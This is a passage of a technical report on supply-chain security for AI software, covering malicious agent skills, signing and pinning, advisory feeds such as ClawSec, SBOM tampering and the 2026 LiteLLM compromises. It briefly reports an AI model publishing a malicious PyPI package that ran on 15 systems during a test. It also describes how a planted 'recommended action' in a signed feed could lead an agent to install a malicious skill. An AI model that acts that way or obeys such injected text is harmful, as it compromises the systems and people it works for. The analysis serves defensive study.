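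ClawHub seems to have had a much higher rate of malicious skills than the other registries. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from it. Estimates of ClawHub's total size in March 2026 range from about 18,000 to 30,000 skills, so the 703 could be 2% or more, although some may have been gone by then. Most of the 703 came from a few large campaigns. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their 157 cases to one actor who imitated well-known brands. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found several skills that had different cover stories but used the same download method and server address. The rate in any registry can therefore rise or fall within days when one attacker uploads a batch or moderators remove it.

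With more than a million skills on GitHub, reviewers have to choose which to check. Seddik ranked repositories by how likely others were to copy from them, using data up to April 2026, and tested the ranking on later copies. Reviewing the top 100 repositories would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. Many of these skills are legitimate, because "high-risk" means only that a skill includes programs, approves tools in advance or tells the agent to do something risky. Even a perfect ranking would have prevented only about a quarter of the adoptions, since roughly half involved new skills.

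### Pinning by content hash

An operator can request a model or skill by its commit hash or record the hashes of its files, so that the company knows it runs exactly the files it reviewed. This would defeat the account takeover and prevent an update from adding a request for the cloud key unnoticed. Hugging Face's loading functions accept a commit hash, but some skill installers have no way to specify one.

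The hash does not cover anything a skill downloads while running. If SKILL.md has the agent read the latest instructions from a website, whoever controls the website can change the agent's behaviour without changing the skill. Such a link is therefore a reason for a reviewer to reject the skill or copy the linked text into it.

Advisories could also use hashes. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, found that attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts. A list of known bad hashes would catch exact copies under any name, which would be useful in an ecosystem where half the files are copies. However, an attacker could evade it by changing one character in a file.

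### Signing models

A publisher can sign a model by signing a list of its files' hashes, as with an index of advisories. The signature shows who published the model and that the files are complete and unchanged. It would help against imitations of well-known brands, provided that users know whose signature to expect, because an imitator can also validly sign files under its own name.

A signed model may still be unsafe. The publisher may have put harmful code in the pickle file, or an intruder may have used the publisher's account to sign the model. An honest publisher may also have signed a model with a backdoor that came from the model they fine-tuned or from poisoned training data. A signature also doesn't show whether the model gives reliable answers.

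A provenance attestation, a signed statement of how someone produced a file, can list the base model, the training data and the training program. If researchers later find a backdoor in the base model, operators can use these attestations to identify the models that came from it. The statement's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever ran the training, and outsiders can rarely repeat an expensive training run to check it.

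### Bills of materials for AI

In an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a useful entry for the chatbot company's model would give its repository, commit, file format, hashes and base model. The entry for the order-lookup skill would give its source repository, commit and permissions, and the packages it installs. The AIBOM records what the company believes it is running. Like an SBOM, it can be wrong or incomplete, and it doesn't show that any item is safe.

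An AIBOM would be most useful when someone finds a problem in a model that the company uses indirectly. If the entry names the base model, staff need only minutes to find every service that uses a derivative. Nguyen and colleagues consider AIBOMs immature as records of security and provenance, and propose combining them with machine-readable vulnerability records for models. These records would also link each model to its derivatives, so that a warning about a model could also cover its fine-tuned and packaged versions. Without them, a company with a complete AIBOM would still have to learn about a dangerous model from the news or its Hugging Face page, and then search the AIBOM by hand.

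## What deployed advisory feeds and scanners actually verify

Few deployed feeds combine all the protections of The Update Framework. The table compares OSV's bulk archives, vendor advisories in the CSAF format, GCVE's directory of publishers, and two ways of reading ClawSec, a feed for AI agents from the security firm Prompt Security. The dates are those of the documentation or standard. None of the publishers describes an expiry date, so a client has no date by which to reject an old copy.

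| Feed | What the signature covers | Who signs | Do old copies expire? | Does the client check by default? | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSV's archives, read by OSV-Scanner offline (February to August 2026) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Signature check not documented | Error if the database is missing or won't load |
| Vendor advisories under CSAF 2.0, such as Red Hat's (2022) | Each advisory | The vendor | No | Depends on the client | Depends on the client |
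| GCVE (June 2026) | The directory of publishers | The GCVE initiative | No expiry described | Yes, in the vulnerability-lookup program | Depends on the client |
| ClawSec Suite (August 2026) | The whole feed | Prompt Security | No expiry described | Yes | Rejects the feed, unless the user has allowed unsigned feeds |
| ClawSec's standalone feed skill (August 2026) | The software release | Prompt Security | No expiry described | No | Stops if the feed is not valid JSON |

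### OSV's archives

OSV continuously exports its database to a public storage service. OSV's *Data sources* (February 2026) describes one file for each record and one archive, `all.zip`, for each ecosystem, which anyone can download over HTTPS. It mentions no signature, hash list or expiry date.

OSV's archives combine records from GitHub, the PyPI Advisory Database, the Rust Advisory Database and other sources with records that OSV converts from the Linux distributions Debian and Alpine. Repackaging removes any protection that a source gives its own files. Even if the Rust database's maintainers signed every change to their repository, a scanner that downloaded OSV's Rust archive would have no signature to check.

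OSV-Scanner can work offline from a downloaded archive. OSV-Scanner's *Offline Mode* (March 2026) says the program does not update its database in this mode and stops with an error if it has none. The developers document no limit on the database's age. If the chatbot company's download job had broken in early April 2026, an offline scan in October would report nothing for CVE-2026-42208, the LiteLLM flaw added to GitHub's database on 24 April.

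Releasebot's *OSV Scanner Updates & Release Notes* (August 2026) reports that the scanner now validates a downloaded archive before storing it. If the database for one ecosystem fails to load, the scanner still matches the others and returns the errors at the end. The validation probably catches incomplete downloads, but it would not catch an altered record in a well-formed archive. Continuing after an error is reasonable because Debian alerts are still useful when the PyPI database is damaged. However, a release script that only counts alerts would treat the unscanned Python packages as clean.

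OSV-Scanner looks for its database in the folder the operator has set. If none is set, it tries the user's cache folder and then the system's temporary folder. On a shared machine, every account can usually write to the temporary folder, so another user might be able to plant a database there. Operators can avoid this by choosing a folder that only the scanner's account can change.

Scanning online avoids having to update a local copy, but the results depend on how current the server is. OWASP's *Offline vs Online Results* (May 2026) describes another scanner, cve-lite, which either queries OSV directly or reads OSV's npm archive, and warns that both modes can give stale results. OSV-Scanner's offline mode also cannot scan by commit, so it would miss flaws like those in Yuzu's submodules.

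An operator can check the archive's age without help from OSV, because every OSV record has a `modified` date. If the newest date in the PyPI archive is a week old, the download job has almost certainly failed.

Signing the archives seems feasible. Google, which runs OSV, already signs vulnerability data in its Assured Open Source Software service. Google Cloud's *Access metadata using Cloud Storage* describes a zip file for each package containing the vulnerability data and its signature. OSV would need only one new signature each time it rebuilt an archive. Since the export runs continuously, an automated process would need access to the signing key, so a signature would mainly protect copies on mirrors and internal servers.

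### What CSAF requires

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is the standard format for vendors' machine-readable advisories. OASIS, a standards body, approved version 2.0 in November 2022. A CSAF advisory is a JSON file that lists the vendor's products and their status for each vulnerability. A supplier can also use the format for VEX statements.

The standard sets different duties for three kinds of publisher:

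- A *CSAF publisher* has to serve valid files with standard names over an encrypted connection.
- A *CSAF provider* also has to publish a metadata file that helps programs find its advisories, along with an index or a feed of them.
- A *CSAF trusted provider* has to do all of this and supply a hash and an OpenPGP signature for every advisory. It must also make its public key available.

A vendor can comply with CSAF without signing anything, but Red Hat publishes a hash file and a signature file with each of its CSAF advisories.

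Trusted providers sign individual advisories, but the standard does not require them to sign the index, so a mirror could remove an advisory and its line in the index. Each advisory has its own version number and revision history, so a client that kept the previous copy could detect a rollback. The client also has to fetch the vendor's key, decide whether to trust it, and check the signatures.

### GCVE's signed directory

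GCVE, the decentralised alternative to CVE, signs its directory of publishers and leaves the advisories to them. The directory lists each publisher's number, names and the web addresses of its records. According to Dulaunoy (June 2026), GCVE publishes the directory as a JSON file with a separate SHA-512 signature file, and distributes the public keys over the web and through DNS.

A client verifies the directory with the key, looks up the publishers it has chosen to trust and downloads records from their servers. If it gets the key from the same web server as the directory, the signature adds little, because an intruder there could replace all three. Comparing that key with the one in DNS would force the attacker to change two systems. A client can also save the key on its first visit and ask a person to investigate if a different one appears later.

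GCVE publishers may offer their records as files or through a query service. The integrity of the records depends on each publisher's server, its HTTPS connection, and any signing the publisher adds. GCVE strongly recommends its rules for publishers but doesn't require them, so small projects can join easily, but clients must deal with publishers of uneven quality.

An old copy of the directory, unlike an old list of advisories, could let an attacker send a client false advisories in a publisher's name. Suppose a publisher gave up its web domain and GCVE updated the address. An attacker who registered the abandoned domain could send the false advisories if they could also serve the client last year's directory, with its valid signature.

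Vulnerability-lookup, GCVE's main open-source program, verifies the directory and lets operators choose which publishers to follow. Operators who don't want to contact dozens of publishers can also download combined data. GCVE's *Open Data* (September 2026) lists dumps of every source that vulnerability-lookup indexes, including CSAF, OSV and CVE records. Operators who use these dumps rely on the people who compile them as well as on the original publishers.

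### How an entry reaches an agent through ClawSec

ClawSec publishes one JSON file of advisories for OpenClaw and similar agents. According to Prompt Security's *ClawSec Feed* (2026), as of October 2026 the feed combines CVE records from the NVD, community reports, and GitHub advisories that don't have a CVE number yet.

An automated job collects the NVD entries daily at 06:00 UTC, according to the workflow table in the ClawSec repository (April 2026). The job searches for keywords that include product names, such as "OpenClaw" and "Moltbot", and terms for prompt injection. A new flaw in Starlette or PyTorch would probably match none of these, so an operator also needs an ordinary scanner.

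Community reports take a different route. Prompt Security's *ClawSec*, the project's overview as of May 2026, describes how they enter the feed, and the documentation for the client software covers the later steps:

1. Somebody fills in an incident form on the project's GitHub page, giving the severity, the type of problem and the affected skills.
2. A maintainer reviews the report and adds the label "advisory-approved".
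3. An automated process converts it into a feed entry with a number such as CLAW-2026-0042 and a link to the original report.
4. Prompt Security publishes the feed with a separate signature file.
5. On the user's machine, the ClawSec software compares the entry with the installed skills when the agent starts, when the user opens a new session and, optionally, every six hours.
6. If a skill matches, the software notifies the user and asks for approval before removing it.

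These delays can add up to about 30 hours. If a CVE record enters the NVD just after 06:00 on Monday, the job picks it up at 06:00 on Tuesday, and a client that checks every six hours may not receive it until noon. Provisional GitHub entries may shorten this delay for some flaws.

Some entries may also lack the information needed for matching. Prompt Security's sample community entry has a field listing the affected skills and their versions, such as `skill-name@1.0.0`, but the sample NVD entry does not. If real NVD entries also lack this field, the software could report a new flaw but could not match it to an installed skill.

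### Which ClawSec files the signature covers

Whether an agent reads a verified feed depends on which of Prompt Security's tools and scripts it uses. Prompt Security's *ClawSec Suite* (August 2026) describes a package that uses an included public key to check a signature over the feed file itself. By default, the package rejects a feed without a valid signature. The `CLAWSEC_ALLOW_UNSIGNED_FEED` setting turns off this requirement, and Prompt Security advises using it only during a temporary migration.

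The suite also includes a signed copy of the feed as a fallback. If it uses this copy whenever a download fails, an attacker who blocked the download could leave the agent with only the advisories that existed when Prompt Security released the package. The copy's signature would remain valid however old the copy was. The suite's state file has a place for the date of the last feed, and comparing that date with the date of the feed being loaded would be enough to detect a rollback, but Prompt Security does not describe such a check.

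The same documentation includes a script called "Quick feed check", which downloads the feed without verifying its signature. The script checks only that the file has a version field and a list of advisories, then prints entries it has not seen before. An attacker could send a file with an empty list, and the script would print "FEED_OK - no new advisories", giving the user little reason to suspect a problem.

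Prompt Security's *ClawSec Feed* (August 2026) documents version 0.0.11 of a separate skill. Users can verify the software release with a signed list of hashes, which covers the archive containing the skill and a copy of the feed from the day of release. For newer advisories, the skill's scripts download the current feed directly from GitHub and check only that it is valid JSON. A file containing only an empty pair of braces would pass this check, and the script that looks for affected skills would then find no names to compare and give no warning.

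That script's matching is also crude, because it checks only whether an installed skill's folder name appears anywhere in the feed's list of affected skills and ignores the version. An installed skill called "helper" would trigger a warning about "helper-plus", and a user who had upgraded from a malicious release to a safe one would keep getting the alert. Missed matches are more serious, since a renamed copy of a malicious skill would not match, and attackers on ClawHub commonly rename their skills.

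Prompt Security has improved its verification during 2026. In ClawHub's April copy of *clawsec-feed* version 0.0.6, the installation script compared the skill's files with hashes from the same release but checked no signature, so an attacker who could replace the files could also have replaced the hashes. By August the instructions included the signed hash list, but the installation script further down the page still did not check the list's signature, so users had to run the verification separately.

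Prompt Security recommends installing the suite through ClawHub's command-line program, using a command that fetches the program's newest version each time, much as LiteLLM's build script did with Trivy. The manual method checks a signature and a key fingerprint, but the same installation script contains both the key and the fingerprint, so an attacker who could edit the script could change both. The check protects against such an attacker only if users follow Prompt Security's instruction to confirm the fingerprint through another channel before first use.

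### Unsigned sources and a model that reads the feed

Prompt Security's software copies most of ClawSec's entries from web services and signs the result. If someone altered a record before the software copied it, the signature would cover the altered text.

An NVD entry in the feed includes the address of the original record, and a community entry is marked as a community report and links to the GitHub discussion. A person who doubts an entry can look up the original in a minute or two. An agent could do the same, but the documented procedure does not require it.

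For community reports, the maintainer's review is the main protection. A careless or compromised maintainer could approve a false report against a competitor's skill, and its signature would still be valid. Requiring users to approve each removal would limit the damage. The suite's guarded installation also stops on a match until the user has seen the advisory and confirmed a second time. But users who often get false warnings may get used to confirming them.

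Feeds for agents have an additional weakness because an agent may read the description and recommended action, which a scanner ignores when it checks the version range. In a community report, that text comes partly from a stranger. An attacker could write a plausible report whose recommended action tells the agent to install a "patched" skill from an unfamiliar address. If the maintainer missed it, the instruction would arrive in a correctly signed feed from a security company, which the agent has reason to trust. In its May 2026 audit of the skill (*clawsec-feed*, 2026), the marketplace ClawHub advises users to treat advisories as prompts for review, not as automatic instructions to change or remove software.

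The software that checks the feed also runs under the same account as the skills it checks. The public key, the record of past advisories and the list of advisories to ignore are all files in the user's folders. A malicious skill that can edit files could replace the key or add itself to the ignore list with an invented reason. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping those files where the agent cannot write to them or by running the checks on another machine.

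### Tampering with the inventory before a scan

An attacker can hide a vulnerability by changing a component's version in the inventory, just as they could by deleting the advisory, and signing the feed can't prevent it. In *Supply Chain Insecurity* (December 2024), Özkan, Zou and Singelée tested how easily someone with permission to edit a project could do this, such as a malicious employee or an outsider who had taken over a developer's computer.

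Researchers examined software bill of materials (SBOM) generators for eight programming languages, including Python, C++, Java and JavaScript. Most of the generators read versions from the project's dependency files, so editing those files changes the SBOM. In the C++ test, a project used version 1.9.0 of Poco, a library with a memory flaw in versions before 1.13. When the researchers changed the version in the dependency file to 1.13, the generator Syft listed 1.13. A scanner using that SBOM would have missed the flaw, although the project still contained the old code.

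The same approach worked on every generator they could test except those for Maven, the Java build tool, and Rust's Cargo. Maven fetches libraries again when a developer changes its dependency file, so the installed version tends to end up matching the false number. The Python generator read `requirements.txt` and recorded no component hashes. At the chatbot company, someone could edit that file to list PyTorch 2.6.0 while the server still ran 2.5.1, and a scan of the resulting SBOM would not report CVE-2025-32434.

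Signing the SBOM would not have helped, because the change came before the supplier created it. Tools that verify each step of a build would not have stopped the change either, since developers routinely make legitimate edits to dependency files. For their tests, Özkan and colleagues assumed that suppliers sign SBOMs and send them over encrypted connections, but they report that these assumptions often fail in practice. They also found several security weaknesses in popular tools that read SBOMs, and noted that such tools rarely use component hashes even when a file contains them. Where nobody checks the signature, an attacker can edit the finished SBOM on its way to the scanner without access to the source code.

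Researchers have since worked on protecting SBOMs in transit, but the 2025 system by Abu Ishgair and colleagues would accept the false Poco entry because it was there before anyone signed the SBOM. Özkan and colleagues propose checking dependencies against public registries and built a prototype for Python. Such a check would test whether a file labelled PyTorch 2.6.0 has the hash that the registry publishes for that release. This works for unmodified packages from a public registry, but it cannot confirm a company's own builds or code that developers have copied and changed.

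An operator can get part of the same protection by scanning a service twice, once from the dependency file or the supplier's SBOM and once from the running container. The installed copy of PyTorch has its own version record, which an attacker would also have to change. If the file lists 2.6.0 and the container holds 2.5.1, the cause may just be a forgotten rebuild, but the operator still needs to investigate the difference before relying on the scan.

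## Attacks on AI packages and on the scanners that check them

An attacker who takes over the publishing of a popular package does not need to tamper with the advisory feed or the inventory. No advisory exists yet when the malicious release comes out, so even a scanner with perfect matching and a validly signed feed will not flag it. Attackers did this to LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they reached it through Trivy, the scanner with the highest recall in the tests by Mandl and colleagues.

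### Two earlier attacks

In December 2022 an attacker exploited the way pip chooses between sources to target users of PyTorch's nightly build, a daily test version. The build needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers distributed from their own server. The attacker published a package with the same name on PyPI, and pip installed that copy instead. The malicious copy stole keys and other files from the machines where it ran. PyTorch's developers warned everyone who had installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December.

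In December 2024 attackers hijacked the release process of Ultralytics, which makes a popular image-recognition package, and published two versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. A few days later they published two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. The first two versions had genuine provenance attestations and the later two had none, which helped PyPI's staff work out what had happened.

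### March 2026: from Trivy to LiteLLM

Many companies run Trivy inside their build systems, where it may have access to passwords and publishing credentials. Aqua Security (2026), which develops Trivy, traces the March attack to a theft from Trivy's own build system.

1. In late February attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and extracted an access token with broad permissions.
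2. On 1 March Trivy's team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials. According to the CVE record in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), this took a few days, and the team did not cancel every old credential at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new credentials during those days.
3. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, to code that stole credentials.
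4. LiteLLM's build installed the newest Trivy. The malicious copy could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the developers kept in the same environment.
5. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards.
6. On 27 March they published malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs adds that the same campaign also passed through Checkmarx, another security company.

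LiteLLM's developers blame the shared build environment, the long-lived credentials stored in it and the unpinned copy of Trivy. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack at step 4 or step 5.

The malicious LiteLLM versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to a server with a name similar to LiteLLM's. Help Net Security reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains. Attackers may not have entered the systems of every company whose domain is in the archive, but these companies have a strong reason to replace any exposed credentials.

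The malware might have stayed up longer if it had worked properly. Callum McMahon, a user, investigated because his computer ran out of memory, an unintended effect of the malware's design, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm the malicious code and find PyPI's security contact (Willison, 2026). Meanwhile, automated accounts flooded the public discussion of the problem with more than a hundred generic comments such as "Worked like a charm". StepSecurity considers this a deliberate attempt to make readers think somebody had already dealt with the attack.

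### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM's developers put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's staff measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine (*LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks*, 2026). Their figure is much more likely to be right, because PyPI received its first report of malware 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload.

The download count also contradicts the shorter figure of 40 minutes. PyPI's staff estimate that people install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which makes 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes, but they counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. At the same rate, there would be about 258,000 installations in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. The staff concluded that 40% to 50% of installations had no pinned version and fetched the newest one. The number of affected machines is probably well below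 119,000, since a build system may download the same package many times a day.

The difference matters to anyone checking whether they were affected. Dholakia and Jaffer published user-contributed scripts that search build logs for the malicious versions. By default, the scripts cover jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. PyPI puts the quarantine at about 13:11, so the default settings would miss jobs that started in the roughly 27 minutes before it.

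### What an advisory could still do

The Python database published its advisory, PYSEC-2026-2, at 16:15 UTC, according to the copy on the mailing-list archive Openwall (2026). The table combines LiteLLM's upload time with the intervals that PyPI's staff measured.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Time since upload |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 0 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report | 1 h 19 min |
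| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the malicious versions | 2 h 32 min |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM's team and PyPI have deleted them | 5 h 21 min |
| 16:15 | The Python database publishes the advisory | 5 h 36 min |

The advisory came three hours after the quarantine, so matching against it could not have prevented any of the downloads from PyPI. The security firm Safety's own record, listed in Safety's *PyPI* (2026), has an identifier dated 25 March. The Python database's record lists another identifier, MAL-2026-2144, whose record may have appeared earlier, but it could have prevented a download only if it had appeared before 13:11.

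An advisory can prevent harm when a package is installed some time before it is used. If the chatbot company had built a container image at noon on 24 March and planned to release it two days later, a scan on 26 March would have found LiteLLM 1.82.8 in time to stop the release. The scan would not have undone the theft of any credentials the build system held at noon.

Otherwise, the advisory mainly helps operators find out that they were affected, and even that requires an inventory from when the malicious version was installed. If staff upgraded LiteLLM on 25 March, a scan on 26 March would find a clean version and raise no alert. A build job that ran in a temporary container may have left only its logs. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises treating any machine that ever installed a malicious version as having exposed all its credentials, even if the package has since been removed.

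Checking whether a machine is affected can run the malware again. LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran its malicious code every time Python started, and pip is a Python program. LiteLLM's developers recommended running `pip show litellm` to check the installed version, but on an affected machine that would have started the malware. pip-audit would do the same if it ran in the affected environment. A scanner that reads the files from outside, without starting anything in the container or environment, is safer.

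The attack on Trivy was public before the attack on LiteLLM, so an advisory might have prevented harm. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 23 March, warned users of the affected images that their build credentials might have been stolen. LiteLLM's developers had installed Trivy another way, but they could have recognised the danger, replaced their PyPI token and possibly prevented the next morning's attack. To do so, they would have needed to know that their build had run Trivy 0.69.4. An SBOM for LiteLLM would not normally list Trivy, because Trivy checks the software but is not part of it. The early warnings may also have lacked detail. Robert (2026), a blogger who followed the attack, finds that the first advisories came quickly but that useful detail arrived only 13 days after 19 March.

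### October 2026: three stolen accounts

After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. They replaced the stored PyPI password with short-lived credentials, signed their container images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to approve releases. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through that process on 21 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the developers' analysis of the cause.

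1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system, the LiteLLM Agent Platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attackers used the key to enter the platform. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, with access to every repository.
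3. The attackers used this token to run build jobs that collected secrets, and obtained the tokens of two more engineers.
4. On 21 October they started a release with one of the stolen tokens and approved it with another.

LiteLLM's developers first suspected that the attackers had taken the tokens from the logs of an internal gateway, and Help Net Security reported this the next day. The developers later marked parts of that account as inaccurate and replaced it with their analysis of 23 October.

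PyPI served the malicious version of LiteLLM from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, though Wiz, a cloud security firm, dates the quarantine to 13:20. Wiz counts about 49,000 downloads of that version. At Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week, people would have downloaded LiteLLM about 230,000 times in the 101 minutes up to 13:20, so about 21% of downloads fetched the malicious version, compared with 46% in March. More users may have started pinning versions or delaying updates after March, but the evidence for this is weak because the estimates come from different sources and downloads vary over the day.

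The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, also describe a component that could load more code from the internet. The malware looked for the model-provider keys that a gateway stores and the login files of AI coding assistants.

About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems, Wiz saw the attackers testing stolen Amazon keys to find out which AI models they could use. An advisory that took as long as the one in March would have appeared at about 17:15 UTC, around an hour after the testing could have begun.

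### Which safeguards failed

Most of the safeguards that LiteLLM's developers had added depended on GitHub accounts that the attackers now controlled. The details in the table come mainly from *Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode* (2026) in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator.

| Safeguard | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI | The release process obtained them as usual and used them to publish the malicious version |
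| Protection against changes to the release code | The attackers switched it off with the owner's token |
| Approval only from an account tied to one laptop | The developers had relaxed the rule that week so that two engineers could ship daily bug fixes |
| Approval by a second person | The attackers approved the release with another stolen token |
| Signed container images | The release process signed the malicious image |
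| Version tags that nobody can move | No effect, because 1.107.0 was a new version |

The controls that LiteLLM's attackers had to defeat were less independent than its developers said on the day of the attack, because one forgotten key led to the owner's token, which led to the other two. A 2-of-3 signing rule is weaker for the same reason when one event exposes several keys.

The laptop rule might have stopped the release, since the attackers had the engineers' tokens but not the laptop. It is hard to be sure, because an organisation owner may also be able to change approval rules. The rule had been weakened temporarily for an ordinary business reason, and many such rules probably lapse the same way.

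### Signatures and attestations on the malicious releases

The March versions almost certainly had no provenance attestations, because the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI, outside LiteLLM's release process. PyPI's staff point out that users can notice when a release lacks the attestation a project's releases normally carry. But LiteLLM adopted the system that produces attestations only after the attack, so a missing one would not have looked unusual in March.

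In October, the container images had valid signatures. Dholakia and Jaffer had published instructions for checking an image against LiteLLM's public key, and anyone who followed them for version 1.107.0 would presumably have seen the check succeed. The signature correctly showed that LiteLLM's release process had produced the image.

It is less certain whether the seven PyPI files for 1.107.0 carried valid attestations, since Help Net Security describes only the container image's build records. The files may well have had attestations, because LiteLLM's developers published through a system that supports them and the attackers used the real release process. If so, a user who checked only that an attestation existed and came from LiteLLM's own workflow would have accepted the malicious files, as with the first malicious Ultralytics versions in 2024.

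The container image's build records gave the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen, instead of "BerriAI/litellm", because the attackers had altered the release process to take its code from this lookalike. A person could easily overlook the hyphen, but a program that compared the recorded source with the expected name would have rejected the image. This check works only for operators who stored the expected name beforehand and who compare the two before running the image.

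Comparing a package with its public source code takes more work but doesn't depend on the records being accurate. The official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub does not contain the malware, so a comparison would have revealed files in the package that were missing from the source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing gateway library, recommends this comparison. LiteLLM's developers did it in March for 20 earlier releases on PyPI.

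### Further attacks in 2026

In November attackers hijacked the official Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, to distribute malware that steals login details. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that they published two malicious versions in roughly half an hour. As in the March attack on LiteLLM, blocking only the first malicious version would have left an operator exposed to the second. It is safer to go back to an exact older version until the maintainers regain control.

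According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its model Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security evaluation, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

### Pinning with hashes

A lockfile that contained hashes and was written before the attack would have protected its users in all of the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx. Dholakia and Jaffer report that the March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image because the image pinned its dependencies. In October the attackers produced the image itself, so it gave no such protection, but operators who had requested an earlier image by its digest were safe.

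Pinning a version without a hash is weaker than pinning it with one. Anyone who selected trivy-action by a version tag in March was probably running malware, since the attackers had moved nearly all the tags to malicious code. PyPI's staff recommend naming the exact commit. They also warn that `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output is not a proper lockfile.

PyPI doesn't let publishers replace an existing file, but they may have a legitimate reason to add one to an old release, such as a build for a new version of Python. An attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious build to a version that thousands of projects have pinned by number. PyPI's limits on adding files to old releases largely protect people who pin without hashes from this attack. The limits would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM, because the attackers published new version numbers each time.

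Pinning also has to cover transitive dependencies. A company that never installed LiteLLM directly could have received the malicious version through an agent framework that depends on it.

### Publishing credentials and isolated scanners

PyPI's Trusted Publishers system lets a maintainer register the workflow that may publish a package. PyPI then gives that workflow a credential that expires shortly after each release. This would probably have stopped the March attack, because the malicious Trivy would have had no long-lived PyPI token to steal. Telnyx's developers adopted the system after their own package was attacked, according to Akamai (2026).

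Mozilla.ai's guide goes further and claims that with this system "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". The October attack shows that this is too strong. The attackers had no PyPI credential, but they controlled developers' GitHub accounts and could change the workflow that PyPI trusted. Mozilla.ai's own project, which the guide describes, may have other protections, but the claim does not hold for the system in general. Even when PyPI credentials are short-lived, attackers can target GitHub accounts, and the stolen GitHub tokens were long-lived.

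Isolating scanners from secrets is probably the easiest of the defences that would have stopped the March attack. A scanner needs to read the software and download advisories, but it doesn't need the credentials used to publish the software. LiteLLM's developers added isolated environments to the new release process that produced version 1.83.0 on 30 March, according to Dholakia and Jaffer. A malicious scanner in its own environment could still give false results or steal source code, but it could not publish a package. Isolation would have been much less useful in October, because the attackers could write their own build jobs to collect the secrets.

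Isolation and short-lived credentials both depend on the team cancelling credentials once they leak. Trivy's team replaced its credentials incompletely, LiteLLM's team left a key active that it had already marked for cancellation, and Ultralytics left a token valid after the first attack. In each case, people knew of a leak before the attack that followed. Keeping a dated list of exposed credentials and testing that each one no longer works might have prevented more damage in these incidents than any change to scanning.

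### The case for waiting

Because most hijacked releases on PyPI disappear within hours, an operator can avoid them by refusing very new versions. PyPI's staff call this a dependency cooldown and give three days as an example. In pip, version 26.1 or later, the setting is:

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

"P3D" means three days after upload. The installer uv has a similar option. The table applies waits of different lengths to the malicious releases with known exposure times.

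| Malicious release | Time available | One-day wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Trivy container images, March 2026 | 3 days 7 h | Not avoided | Avoided except for the last 7 h | Avoided |
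| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |

The last two rows are hypothetical, because pip's setting doesn't cover container images and people who install nightly builds want the newest version. The Trivy row also depends on the assumption that the first malicious image stayed available for the whole period. Even so, it suggests that three days may not be enough for a tool outside PyPI.

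Waiting to install a new release works partly because other people install it sooner. McMahon found the malware in LiteLLM because he had installed it. If everybody waited three days, there might be nobody to notice malware during those days, and attackers could also write malware that stays inactive for a week. However, security firms and volunteers also scan new releases without using them in real work. Researchers at Aikido discovered the May 2026 attack that released malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and the mistralai package. PyPI automatically quarantines a package based on combined reports from a group of trusted reporters. In the Telnyx case, this took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, 45 minutes longer than the manual quarantine of LiteLLM.

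### The case for patching fast

Waiting to update leaves known flaws open. Lbath and colleagues found that exploited flaws typically reach CISA's list within days of the CVE record, so a three-day wait could use up all the time an operator has. LiteLLM's developers expect AI agents to shorten that time further.

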